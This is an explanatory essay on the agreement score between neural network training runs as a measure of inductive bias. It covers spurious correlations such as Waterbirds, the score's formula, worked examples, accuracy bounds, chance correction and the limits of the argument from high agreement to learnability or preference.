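# The agreement score as a measure of how well a hypothesis fits a learning algorithm's inductive bias

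## Why training data leave the choice of hypothesis to the learning algorithm

The agreement score measures how repeatable the results of training a neural network are. To compute it, researchers train two or more networks on the same labelled examples, varying only the random choices in training, and count how often the networks predict the same label for inputs not used in training. A score of 1 means that they always agree. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) used the score to search for ways of labelling a set of images on which networks generalise, meaning that they also label new images correctly. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) then interpreted it as a measure of how well a given labelling rule matches a network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others.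 This interpretation rests on the fact that training examples alone do not determine which rule a network learns.

### Counting the hypotheses that fit

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In supervised learning, it is trained on examples that are already labelled. A hypothesis here is a rule that gives every input a label, including inputs outside the training set. Atanov and colleagues call such a labelling a task, and Benoit and colleagues also call it a labelling function.

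Suppose a learning algorithm has to sort ten photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Six of them are labelled and form the training set: three waterbirds in front of water and three landbirds in front of trees. A hypothesis that fits the training data must get these six right, but it can label the other four either way. So 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 hypotheses fit the training data equally well (counting two hypotheses as one if they label all ten photographs alike). Only one of the 16 gets all four new photographs right, while four get three right, six get two, four get one, and one gets none. A hypothesis picked at random from the 16 would get two of the four right on average, the same as tossing a coin for each photograph. Even with six hundred photographs in the training set, 16 hypotheses would still fit, because the training data would still not determine the labels of the same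 four new ones.

For *q* classes and *n* unseen inputs, there are *q*ⁿ possible hypotheses, as Benoit and colleagues note. Atanov and colleagues tested their networks on 5,000 held-out images with two possible labels, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, a number with more than 1,500 digits. The count assumes a classifier flexible enough to represent any labelling. Neural networks come close to that, since Atanov and colleagues' networks learned every label even when 45,000 training images were labelled at random.

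A person might think of two of the 16 hypotheses, one based on the shape of the bird and the other on the background.

| Unseen photograph | Label by shape | Label by background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | waterbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | landbird | landbird |

Both hypotheses are perfect on the six training photographs, and they part ways on half of the new ones.

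### Spurious hypotheses and distribution shift

If the aim is to recognise birds, the background hypothesis is spurious, meaning that it fits the training data but fails under distribution shift, when the mix of inputs in later use differs from the mix in training. In the example, water lies behind every waterbird in the training set but behind only one of the two new waterbirds. The six labels cannot show that the background is the wrong feature to use, because someone sorting the pictures by habitat could have supplied the same labels, in which case shape would be the spurious rule.

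*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a real dataset built on this pattern. Its 4,795 training images combine bird photographs from one collection with water or land backgrounds from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land, whereas in the test set both kinds of bird appear equally often on either background. A classifier that used only the background would therefore score 50% on the test set.

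Sagawa and colleagues first trained networks to minimise only the average error on the training labels. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or more simply, plain training. The networks fitted the training set perfectly. Their accuracy was 97.3% on new images in the same proportions as the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The two hypotheses do not fit this form of Waterbirds quite equally well, because the background hypothesis misclassifies all 240 training images in which bird and background conflict. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report what happens without those images, when shape and background coincide throughout the training set. They used a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on other images. With the full training set, plain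 training gave 93.6% accuracy on the test images and 74.9% in the worst group. Without the 240 conflicting images, these fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. The training set had shrunk by only 5%, so a shortage of data can hardly explain the drop. The networks had lost the evidence against the background hypothesis.

### What makes the choice

A network trained on the reduced set still learns one of the vast number of hypotheses that fit. The learning algorithm must determine which one, since the labels do not. Here, "learning algorithm" means everything apart from the training data that shapes the result: the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged), the initialisation (the starting values of its weights), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step) and any pretraining.

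Roder and Schweighofer trained the same kind of network on the same reduced set, but with heavy augmentation, which blends training images with one another and alters their colours. Overall accuracy fell from 68.4% to 61.5%, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. The networks relied more on the background even though the original photographs were the same.

A learning algorithm does not return the same network every time, so Atanov and colleagues describe it as a distribution over trained models. They write *w* ~ 𝒜(𝒟), meaning that the final weights *w* are drawn at random from a distribution that the learning algorithm 𝒜 and the labelled dataset 𝒟 determine. The randomness comes from the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and CUDA, the software that runs the calculations on graphics processors, which can introduce tiny numerical differences between runs.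 When they held all three fixed, two runs gave identical predictions. When they let any one vary, the predictions differed on some of the test images. In practice, researchers get separate runs by changing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator.

For the six bird photographs, this distribution could differ greatly between learning algorithms. With one algorithm, all of a hundred runs might learn the background hypothesis. With another, sixty might classify by background and forty by shape. With a third, each run might learn its own mixture. All of these runs would classify every training photograph correctly.

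Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm favour some of the hypotheses that fit the training data over others. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) cites Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, and widens it to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful for the bird photographs, because all 16 hypotheses are consistent with the examples and the only difficulty is choosing among them.

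A learner needs bias in this sense, because without any it would have no reason to prefer one of the 16 hypotheses to another and would have to choose at random. No bias is best for every purpose. Gordon and desJardins mention the "no free lunch" results, which show that no learner beats another when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. One learner can still be better than another on the problems that actually come up.

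Benoit and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that when several hypotheses fit the training data, plain training converges to the one most aligned with the learning algorithm's inductive bias. This is close to true by definition, since inductive bias means whatever determines which of those hypotheses the algorithm chooses. Testing the claim requires a way to measure a hypothesis's alignment before seeing which one the algorithm chooses. The agreement score is a candidate for that measurement.

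### Strength and correctness of a bias

A bias can narrow the learner's choice to a few hypotheses and still prevent it from selecting the true one. Turney's 1994 technical note, *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, discusses Utgoff's 1986 distinction between the strength of a bias and its correctness. A strong bias confines the learner to relatively few hypotheses, and a correct bias allows it to select the true hypothesis.

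A learner that always chooses the shape hypothesis from the 16 has the strongest possible bias, and that bias is correct if the aim is to recognise birds. A learner that always chooses the background hypothesis has an equally strong but incorrect bias. A learner that might choose any of the 16 has a weak bias, which counts as correct because the learner can still choose the shape hypothesis, although it rarely will.

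As the last case suggests, Utgoff's terms suit learners that rule hypotheses out altogether. Turney calls this an exclusive bias and contrasts it with a preferential bias, under which the learner could adopt either of two hypotheses but tends towards one. Networks that can fit random labels exclude very little, so their bias is mostly preferential. Turney adapts a definition of preference from unpublished work by Schaffer, in which a learner prefers one hypothesis to another if what it learns can be expected to agree more with the first than with the second. If the learner prefers the first even when the data support both equally, it has a bias towards it.

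Turney studied repeatability across different batches of data, not across random seeds. He pointed out that strengthening a learner's bias always makes its results more repeatable, whatever the direction of the bias. For example, a program that labels every photograph "waterbird" is perfectly repeatable. The main reason for caution about the agreement score is that it also measures repeatability, so two networks that both classify photographs by their background agree just as well as two that have both learned to recognise birds.

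### Reproducible, learnable, preferred

It helps to distinguish three claims about a hypothesis, because a high agreement score can easily seem to support all of them.

A hypothesis is reproducible when separate runs trained on its labels make the same predictions on unseen inputs, whatever those predictions are. Suppose somebody labels the six training photographs by shape and trains two networks on them, but both networks learn to classify by the background. They will agree on all four new photographs, so the shape hypothesis is reproducible on this training set even though neither network has learned anything about the shape of birds.

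A hypothesis is learnable only if runs trained on its labels also predict its labels on unseen inputs. This condition is stricter than reproducibility, because runs that all recover a hypothesis must also agree with one another, but runs can agree without recovering it. The two networks just described match the shape hypothesis on only two of the four new photographs, so shape is reproducible but not learnable from those six examples. It may well be learnable from others. Roder and Schweighofer plainly trained networks on the full Waterbirds training set, which includes 240 conflicting images, and these networks gave the label that goes with the bird on 93.6% of test images.

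A learning algorithm prefers one hypothesis to another when plain training produces the first, even though both fit the training data equally well. Testing for a preference therefore requires a training set on which the two hypotheses coincide, such as Waterbirds without the 240 conflicting images. Networks trained on that set scored 68.4%, between the 50% of a pure background rule and the 100% of a pure shape rule. Half of the test images show a bird on its usual background. The networks probably got nearly all of these right, since every training image was of this kind. If so, they got only about 37% of the conflicting images right and followed the background on the other 63%. By Turney's definition they preferred background to shape, although not overwhelmingly. The same kind of network can thus largely learn the shape hypothesis when the training images distinguish it from the background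 hypothesis, but lean towards the background when they do not.

The agreement score directly measures only one of these three properties, reproducibility. The hypothesis only supplies the training labels; the score then compares the networks' predictions with each other, not with the hypothesis or a rival. On the six bird photographs, shape and background supply identical training labels, so they must get identical scores, and the score cannot show which of them a network would choose. Researchers can score the two separately on a more varied set of photographs, where their labels differ. That leaves the question of how strong the evidence from a high score on such a set is that a hypothesis is learnable, or that a network would prefer it to a rival.

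## How the agreement score is defined and computed

The idea for the score came from a puzzle about random labels. A network can fit random labels perfectly, but nobody can check whether it labels new images correctly, because new images have no correct labels. Treating the network's own predictions as correct would give it perfect accuracy, but Atanov and colleagues point out that a second network trained on the same random labels from a different starting point would then score badly, because it predicts different labels. When the labels follow the content of the images, such as animals against vehicles, the two networks make similar predictions.

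### The formula

Atanov and colleagues turn this comparison into a number:

AS(*τ*; *X*ₜᵣ, *X*ₜₑ) = 𝔼 𝔼 [*f*(*x*; *w*₁) = *f*(*x*; *w*₂)], where *w*₁, *w*₂ ~ 𝒜(𝒟(*X*ₜᵣ, *τ*)) and *x* ~ *X*ₜₑ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *τ* | the hypothesis, which gives each training input a label |
| *X*ₜᵣ, *X*ₜₑ | the training inputs and the unseen (test) inputs |
| 𝒟(*X*ₜᵣ, *τ*) | the training inputs together with the labels that *τ* gives them |
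| 𝒜 | the learning algorithm |
| *w*₁, *w*₂ | the final weights of two networks from separate training runs |
| *f*(*x*; *w*) | the label that a network with weights *w* predicts for input *x* |
| [ … ] | 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true, 0 if it is false |
| first 𝔼 | the average over all pairs of runs that the algorithm could produce |
| second 𝔼 | the average over the unseen inputs |

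The hypothesis appears only in 𝒟(*X*ₜᵣ, *τ*), so its labels for the unseen inputs don't affect the score. Researchers can therefore compute the score on unlabelled images.

Benoit and colleagues use the same formula but write the learning algorithm 𝒜 as a subscript to AS. The subscript is a useful reminder that a hypothesis's agreement score may change with the learning algorithm. The score may also change with the training inputs and the unseen inputs.

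Other papers count disagreements instead. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) uses the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two runs predict different labels. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) calls the same share "churn". For two runs on the same training data, both equal 1 − AS, so a churn of 8% means an agreement score of 0.92. Jiang and colleagues' definition also covers runs on different training data, which the agreement score does not.

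### Measuring it

In practice, the measurement takes five steps:

1. Label the training inputs with the hypothesis.
2. Train a network on them until it fits the labels.
3. Train a second network on the same labelled inputs with a different random seed.
4. Run both networks on the unseen inputs and record the labels that they predict.
5. Divide the number of inputs with matching predictions by the total number of unseen inputs.

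Atanov and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network, a ResNet-18, for 100 passes through the training images and then compared the two on the 5,000 held-out ones. If the predictions matched on 4,300 of these, the score would be 0.86. For random labels, they drew the labels once and kept them fixed, so that both networks learned from the same ones. (To search for new hypotheses, they used a faster approximation that they could optimise by gradient descent.)

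The comparison ignores how confident the networks are. If one network gives class 1 a probability of 0.49 and the other gives it 0.51, they disagree, whereas 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement. Disagreements could therefore be mostly near-ties. Bhojanapalli and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by comparing the networks' probabilities for all ten classes as well as their top choices. Churn between runs was 7.96%, and the corresponding probability-based measure was 9.23%. The probabilities differed substantially, so near-ties cannot be the whole explanation.

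### A worked example

The formula becomes simpler for one input at a time. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible runs predicts class 1 for some image, and the rest predict class 0. Two runs with separate seeds are independent draws, so both predict class 1 with probability *p* × *p*, and both predict class 0 with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). They therefore agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

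The agreement score is the probability of agreement averaged over the unseen inputs. With more than two classes, the probability for each input is the sum of the squared shares of all the classes.

In an example with ten unseen inputs, all runs predict class 1 for six, 90% of runs predict class 1 for another two, and the runs split evenly on the last two.

| Unseen inputs | *p* | Probability that two runs agree | Expected matches |
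|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | | | 8.64 |

The agreement score is 8.64 / 10 = 0.864.

With two classes, the probability of agreement on an input is lowest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. The true score therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, although an estimate from a single pair of networks can fall below 0.5 by chance.

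*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) uses the name "agreement score" for a different measure, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. This measure is the largest share of runs that predict the same label for an input. In the example, it is 1 for the first six inputs, 0.9 for the next two and 0.5 for the last two. The average is 0.88, compared with 0.864 under the pairwise formula. Atanov and colleagues and Benoit and colleagues both cite the 2019 paper in connection with the agreement score, but they use the pairwise formula.

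### More than two runs

The score from one pair of networks is only an estimate of the average over all possible pairs. If the four unstable inputs in the example vary independently, about 17% of pairs will agree on all ten inputs and score 1, while just under 1% will agree on only six and score 0.6. With 5,000 inputs, much of this variation averages out, unless changing the seed shifts many predictions together.

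Training more networks gives a better estimate. *R* runs form *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs, and the estimate is the average score over all of them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 networks for each condition, which makes 4,950 pairs. These pairs share networks, so they carry much less information than 4,950 separately trained pairs would.

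Counting pairs of runs is better than substituting the observed share of runs for *p* in the formula, because the substitution also counts each network as agreeing with itself. For example, if nine runs out of ten predict class 1 for an image, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 0.80. Substituting 0.9 into the formula gives 0.82. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows.

### What the score implies about accuracy

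If two runs usually agree, there must be some set of labels for the unseen inputs that the runs usually predict. Atanov and colleagues make this precise with two inequalities:

ACC(majority labels) ≥ AS ≥ 2 · ACC(any labels) − 1.

ACC is the average accuracy of all runs on the unseen inputs, measured against the labels in brackets. The majority label of an input is the one that most runs predict for it. "Any labels" can be the true labels, the majority labels or made-up labels. The training labels stay the same throughout.

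The first inequality holds for each input separately. A run predicts the majority label with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Two runs agree with probability *p* · *p* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *p*). This is an average of *p* and 1 − *p*, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Averaging over the unseen inputs gives the first inequality.

For the second, let *a* and *b* be the predictions of two runs for an input, and let *c* be any label. Then

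[*a* = *b*] ≥ [*a* = *c*] + [*b* = *c*] − 1.

If both predictions equal *c*, they equal each other, and both sides are 1. If only one equals *c*, the right side is 0, and if neither does, it is −1. The left side is never below 0, so the inequality holds in every case. Averaging over runs and inputs turns the left side into AS and each bracket on the right into ACC, which completes the proof. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove the same result in a different form, that the churn between two networks cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. They note that Madani and others had published a similar result in 2004.

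In the worked example, suppose the true label of all ten inputs is class 1. Average accuracy is then (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.88. Class 1 is also the majority label for every input (either label can be used for the two inputs on which the runs split evenly), so the inequalities become 0.88 ≥ 0.864 ≥ 0.76.

Suppose instead that the true label of the six stable inputs is class 0. Every run gets all six wrong, and average accuracy falls to (6 × 0 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.28. The agreement score is still 0.864 because the networks and their predictions have not changed. The second inequality still holds but gives no information, since 2 × 0.28 − 1 is negative. Similarly, networks that all classify birds by the background have high agreement but low accuracy on photographs where the bird and background conflict.

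A low score is more informative about accuracy than a high one. Rearranging the second inequality shows that average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + AS)/2 for any set of labels. If a hypothesis has a score of 0.6, its runs cannot average more than 80% accuracy on the unseen inputs. This is why Atanov and colleagues describe a high score as a necessary condition for generalisation. With a score of 0.864, the runs must match their own majority labels between 86.4% and 93.2% of the time, but those labels may be unrelated to the hypothesis that supplied the training labels.

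### Chance level

Whether a score is high depends on how often the networks would agree by chance. If two networks each predict both classes equally often, and their predictions are otherwise unrelated, they agree on 50% of inputs. If both predict class 1 for 90% of inputs, unrelated predictions agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Two networks that predict class 1 for every input have a score of 1.

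Atanov and colleagues used untrained networks with random weights as a source of labels. Such a network usually gave every image the same label, so the resulting hypothesis had a trivially high agreement score. They therefore ranked the images by the network's output and put half of them in each class. Their human-made hypotheses also split the images evenly, with five CIFAR-10 classes against the other five, so 0.5 is a sensible baseline for both kinds of hypothesis.

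When the classes are unequal, Cohen's kappa offers a correction. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image networks, gives the formula and credits it to a 1960 paper by Cohen. With AS as the observed agreement, it is

κ = (AS − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when two networks agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A score of 0.85 with balanced classes gives κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. With a 90/10 split, the same score gives κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17.

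Correcting for chance also matters in the worked example, where 88% of all predictions are for class 1. Chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79, so kappa is only about 0.36. If every run instead predicted class 0 for three of the six stable inputs, and 90% of runs predicted class 0 for one of the next two, the agreement score would still be 0.864. But the predictions would be split evenly between the classes, and kappa would be about 0.73.

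Kappa can reverse a ranking based on raw agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether language models' written reasoning is faithful. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases in one category and 80.8% in another, but kappa was 0.35 in the first and 0.42 in the second.

The correction has several versions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa all use the same formula, and that Cohen's version estimates chance agreement from how often each class occurs. Two runs of one learning algorithm usually predict each class about equally often, so the choice of version should matter little here. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses a more serious problem, which is that kappa still depends on these frequencies and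 can require dividing by zero. If two networks label everything class 1, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is 0/0. It is therefore worth reporting the class proportions with the score, and measuring the score for random labels with the same proportions as a baseline.

### Which randomness to vary

The agreement score can distinguish between hypotheses only if something varies between training runs. If the initial weights, the order of the training images and the numerical behaviour of the graphics processor (GPU) are all fixed, the second run repeats the first, so every hypothesis scores exactly 1. Atanov and colleagues found that varying any one of these three produced the same separation between human-made and random labels.

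Rounding differences on a GPU can cause as much variation between trained networks as a completely new set of initial weights. Summers and Dinneen found the same thing in a larger experiment with the original ten CIFAR-10 classes. To find the smallest change that would have this effect, they changed one weight in the first layer of a network by the smallest amount that the computer could represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one test, the altered and unaltered networks had accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85% after three passes through the data. Both ended at about 90%, but over many repetitions this change produced nearly as much variation between final networks as all the other sources together. Training amplifies small differences, so any source of randomness that changes the weights has at least this much effect.

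It is not entirely clear when the amplification happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes reliably made runs diverge early in training, but that this effect faded quickly. Summers and Dinneen found almost as much variation in accuracy when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes. They kept the randomness on until the end of training, which may explain the difference.

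Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained less uniform results than Summers and Dinneen. The table converts both sets of disagreement rates into agreement scores. Except in the row on GPU noise, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures come from ordinary processors (CPUs), where they could remove all numerical noise.

| What varied between runs | Summers and Dinneen, ResNet-14 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ResNet-32 |
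|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.893 | 0.921 |
| Order of training images only | 0.894 | 0.943 |
| GPU noise only | 0.895 | 0.963 |
| All sources available | 0.893 | 0.920 |

In the first experiment, the source of randomness made almost no difference. In the second, GPU noise alone caused less than half as much disagreement as new initial weights did. Two experiments with different networks and training settings are not enough to show which pattern is typical. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) provides some support for a large GPU effect. The standard deviation of test accuracy in its runs was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. This evidence is indirect because two networks can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many images.

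The effects of separate sources of variation are not additive. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CPU runs, new initial weights alone caused 7.87% disagreement and a new image order alone caused 5.74%, but the two together caused only 7.96%. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports the same general conclusion from Summers and Dinneen's work, and adds that controlling a single source does little to reduce overall variation. GPU noise is also hard to control because no seed governs it. Summers and Dinneen could only switch it on or off, and switching it off slowed the calculations by about 15%.

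Atanov and colleagues' result means that researchers can use whichever source of randomness is convenient if they only want to distinguish human-made labels from random ones. But in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, the score for the same labels ranged from 0.920 to 0.963 depending on which sources varied, so a gap of 0.04 between two hypotheses means little unless both were measured with the same sources.

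## The argument from high agreement to inductive bias

Benoit and colleagues justify using the agreement score as a measure of inductive bias in a few sentences of an appendix. An algorithm generalises on a labelling that is aligned with its bias, and it cannot generalise unless separate runs agree, so they use agreement to measure alignment. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. If a hypothesis is aligned with an algorithm's inductive bias, the algorithm generalises on it.
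2. If an algorithm generalises on a hypothesis, separate runs trained on its labels agree on unseen inputs.
3. Therefore, a hypothesis that is aligned with the bias has a high agreement score.
4. A high agreement score rarely has any other cause.
5. Therefore, a hypothesis with a high agreement score is probably aligned with the bias.

Benoit and colleagues state claims 1 and 2, and claim 3 follows from them. The argument also needs claim 4, which they do not state. Agreement is evidence of alignment only if its other causes are rare or have been ruled out. For example, a wet street is poor evidence of rain in a town where lorries wash the streets every morning. Without claim 4, only a low score is informative, because it shows that the hypothesis is not aligned.

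Instead of claim 4, Benoit and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agreement correlated with generalisation. Some are from Atanov and colleagues, who caution that a high agreement score does not generally imply high accuracy.

### From alignment to generalisation

Claim 1 depends on what "aligned" means, and Benoit and colleagues use the word for two properties. When they introduce the score, an aligned hypothesis is a learnable one, meaning that the algorithm generalises on it. Later in the same appendix, they discuss networks that pick one of two hypotheses that fit the training data equally well, and they also call this preference "alignment".

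If "aligned" means learnable, claim 1 is true by definition. The argument then establishes at most that a hypothesis with high agreement is learnable. Showing that the algorithm prefers that hypothesis would take a further argument.

If "aligned" means preferred, claim 1 holds only for a hypothesis that the algorithm prefers to every other hypothesis that fits the training data. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of birds prefers background to shape, but prefers brightness to both. If all three coincide in the training set, its training runs will produce networks that sort by brightness rather than background.

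The agreement score also depends on the amount of training data. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) describes the amount of data needed to learn a task as a clear signature of inductive bias. Its example is the convolutional network, whose design suits images and which can learn to classify them from fewer examples than a plainer multilayer perceptron (MLP). Given a few hundred photographs, perhaps only the convolutional network would generalise on some hypothesis. Both networks might do so if they had enough photographs, and both would then have high scores even though the hypothesis suits the convolutional network better.

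### From generalisation to agreement

Claim 2 is the secure part of the argument, because the inequality between agreement and accuracy guarantees it when accuracy is high. Runs that average 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of unseen inputs. At 75% accuracy, the guaranteed agreement falls to 50%, which is no better than chance for two balanced classes. For example, if two networks each misclassify a different quarter of the photographs, they agree on only half.

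The guarantee weakens further when more than two networks have to agree. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) measures agreement as the number of images that every network classified correctly, divided by the number that at least one classified correctly. Accuracy has to be quite high before networks must get some of the same images right, and the more networks there are, the higher it has to be. For example, two networks with 90% accuracy must both be right on at least 80% of the images. With ten such networks, there may be no image that all of them get right, because each could get a different tenth wrong.

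Real networks usually agree more than this worst case requires. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) conjectures that, for certain classifiers and data, two classifiers trained on separate samples agree on a share of inputs close to their test accuracy. On a ten-class problem, two classifiers with 50% accuracy could agree on none of the inputs, all of them, or any share in between. Under the conjecture, they would agree on about 50%. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, agreement was close to test accuracy, as conjectured.

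The pattern is an observed regularity, not a logical link. It also concerns unseen inputs from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover a test set of photographs in which the bird and background conflict. If it held for every hypothesis and every set of unseen inputs, we could infer accuracy directly from agreement, and claim 4 would be unnecessary.

### Other causes of agreement

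The simplest objection to claim 4 comes from a learner with no randomness. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training photographs and gives each new photograph the label of the most similar stored one. With six training photographs and four new ones, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. Because a second run always repeats the first, all of them have an agreement score of 1, including those with randomly chosen labels.

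The nearest-neighbour classifier nevertheless has a strong inductive bias. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the training photographs, and for each one the classifier returns one of the 16 hypotheses that fit those labels. It therefore recovers 64 of the 1,024 hypotheses and gets at least one new photograph wrong for each of the other 960. The agreement score is the same for both groups, as it would be for a neural network with all its randomness fixed.

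If all the training labels are the same, the agreement score is 1 even when training is random. Suppose the hypothesis is "pelican or not" and the training set contains no pelicans. Every run learns to answer "not a pelican", so the runs always agree. If three of ten new photographs show pelicans, all the runs get the same three wrong. A training set in which one class is dominant also raises the score, but by less.

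Runs may also agree because the learner is too simple to fit the labels. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, analyse agreement between models that predict a number instead of a class. They define the disagreement *D* between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions, and they measure each model's error by its mean squared error (MSE). If *f̄* is the average of the models *f*₁ and *f*₂, then

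*D*(*f*₁, *f*₂) = 2 · [MSE(*f*₁) + MSE(*f*₂) − 2 · MSE(*f̄*)].

For instance, suppose the correct answer is 1 and the models predict 0.2 and 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16. The average prediction is 0.4, with a squared error of 0.36. The formula gives 2 × (0.64 + 0.16 − 0.72) = 0.16, which is the square of the difference between 0.2 and 0.6.

The formula means that two models can disagree substantially only if averaging them would reduce the error substantially. If both already have close to the lowest error possible for models of their kind, and their average is a model of much the same kind, averaging can reduce the error only slightly, so they must nearly agree. This holds even when the lowest possible error is large. In one of Eaton and colleagues' examples, a learner combines models drawn at random from a pool in which almost all are useless and one very rare model is perfect.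 Two small combinations will almost certainly both miss the perfect model, so their errors are large, but the theorem implies that they agree closely.

These results concern numerical predictions and models trained on independent samples, so they do not apply directly to two image classifiers that learn from the same labels. But they suggest how a simple learner could get a high score on random labels. Suppose 70% of the images are randomly labelled class 1. A learner that cannot memorise the labels does best by giving class 1 a probability of 0.7 for every image. Every run then predicts class 1 for every image, so the agreement score is 1. Training networks until they fit every label, as Atanov and colleagues did, guards against this.

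The argument does not account for networks that stay close to their initial weights. Atanov and colleagues found that scores for random labels rose when the training set was very small, and they suggest that the networks may have barely changed during training. A network can probably fit a few labels with only slight changes to its weights.

Untrained networks with different initial weights already agree to some extent. Atanov and colleagues used 32 untrained networks to divide the same images into two classes, and pairs of divisions matched on 68% of the images on average. The minimum possible match is 50%, because their measure ignores which class has which name. Networks that have barely changed during training can therefore agree because of what they shared before it. This shared tendency is part of the algorithm's inductive bias, but it does not depend on whether the training labels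 fit that bias.

### Agreement on a third hypothesis

Networks fully trained on plenty of data with balanced classes can still agree on a rule that nobody had in mind. Suppose all the waterbirds in the six training photographs appear in bright light and all the landbirds in dim light. Shape, background and light then all give the same labels. If every run learns to classify by light, the predictions for four new photographs might be as follows.

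| Unseen photograph | Label by shape | Label by background | Prediction of every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, bright | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land, dim | waterbird | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water, dim | landbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Landbird on land, bright | landbird | landbird | waterbird |

The agreement score is 1, but the runs match the shape labels on only two photographs and the background labels on only two. Both hypotheses are reproducible, but neither is learnable from these six examples. Someone who had considered only shape and background might take the perfect score as evidence for one of them.

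Atanov and colleagues observed something similar in real networks, which often agreed with one another while following neither of two hypotheses that had given the same labels in training. In a related experiment on photographs of faces, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*) selected training images in which age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on faces with every combination of the three. The predictions followed ethnicity most closely, then gender, then age, but no single cue explained the networks' perfect accuracy on new faces of the kind used in training. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks used a further cue that nobody had labelled, though a mixture of the three known cues might also explain the result. The networks' accuracy varied little between runs, which is weaker evidence that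 they learned the same rule than agreement on individual faces would be.

### Learnable but not preferred

An algorithm may be able to learn a hypothesis and still never choose it over a rival. Scimeca and colleagues demonstrated this with simple drawings of shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained networks on drawings in which all four cues predicted the label equally well. In all three architectures they tried, the networks relied on colour. On drawings with all combinations of the cues, their predictions matched the colour labels almost 100% of the time. For two of the architectures, the predictions matched the labels for each other cue only 33.3% of the time, chance level for three classes.

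Networks can learn the other cues. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to classify by one of them, using drawings that included every combination of cues and labels based on that cue alone. Colour no longer fitted these labels, so the networks had to use something else. Which cue networks prefer also depends on which cues predict the label, since they preferred size when colour was no longer among them.

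*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar result for a low-level and a high-level cue. The network favoured the low-level cue when both were equally present. When the experimenters added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network also used the high-level one.

The agreement score may not reflect even a very strong preference of this kind. Suppose networks learn both colour and shape perfectly when the training labels distinguish them. Both agreement scores must then be 1, although the networks might choose colour every time both hypotheses fit the training labels.

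The 2019 paper suggests that the preference may arise because a network that can reduce its errors in two ways settles on whichever it learns first. The hardest cue took by far the most passes through the data to learn. If this explanation is right, preference depends on how quickly a network learns each hypothesis. The agreement score compares networks only after training, so a hypothesis that takes a long time to learn can score as high as one that networks learn almost at once.

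### The case for a controlled comparison

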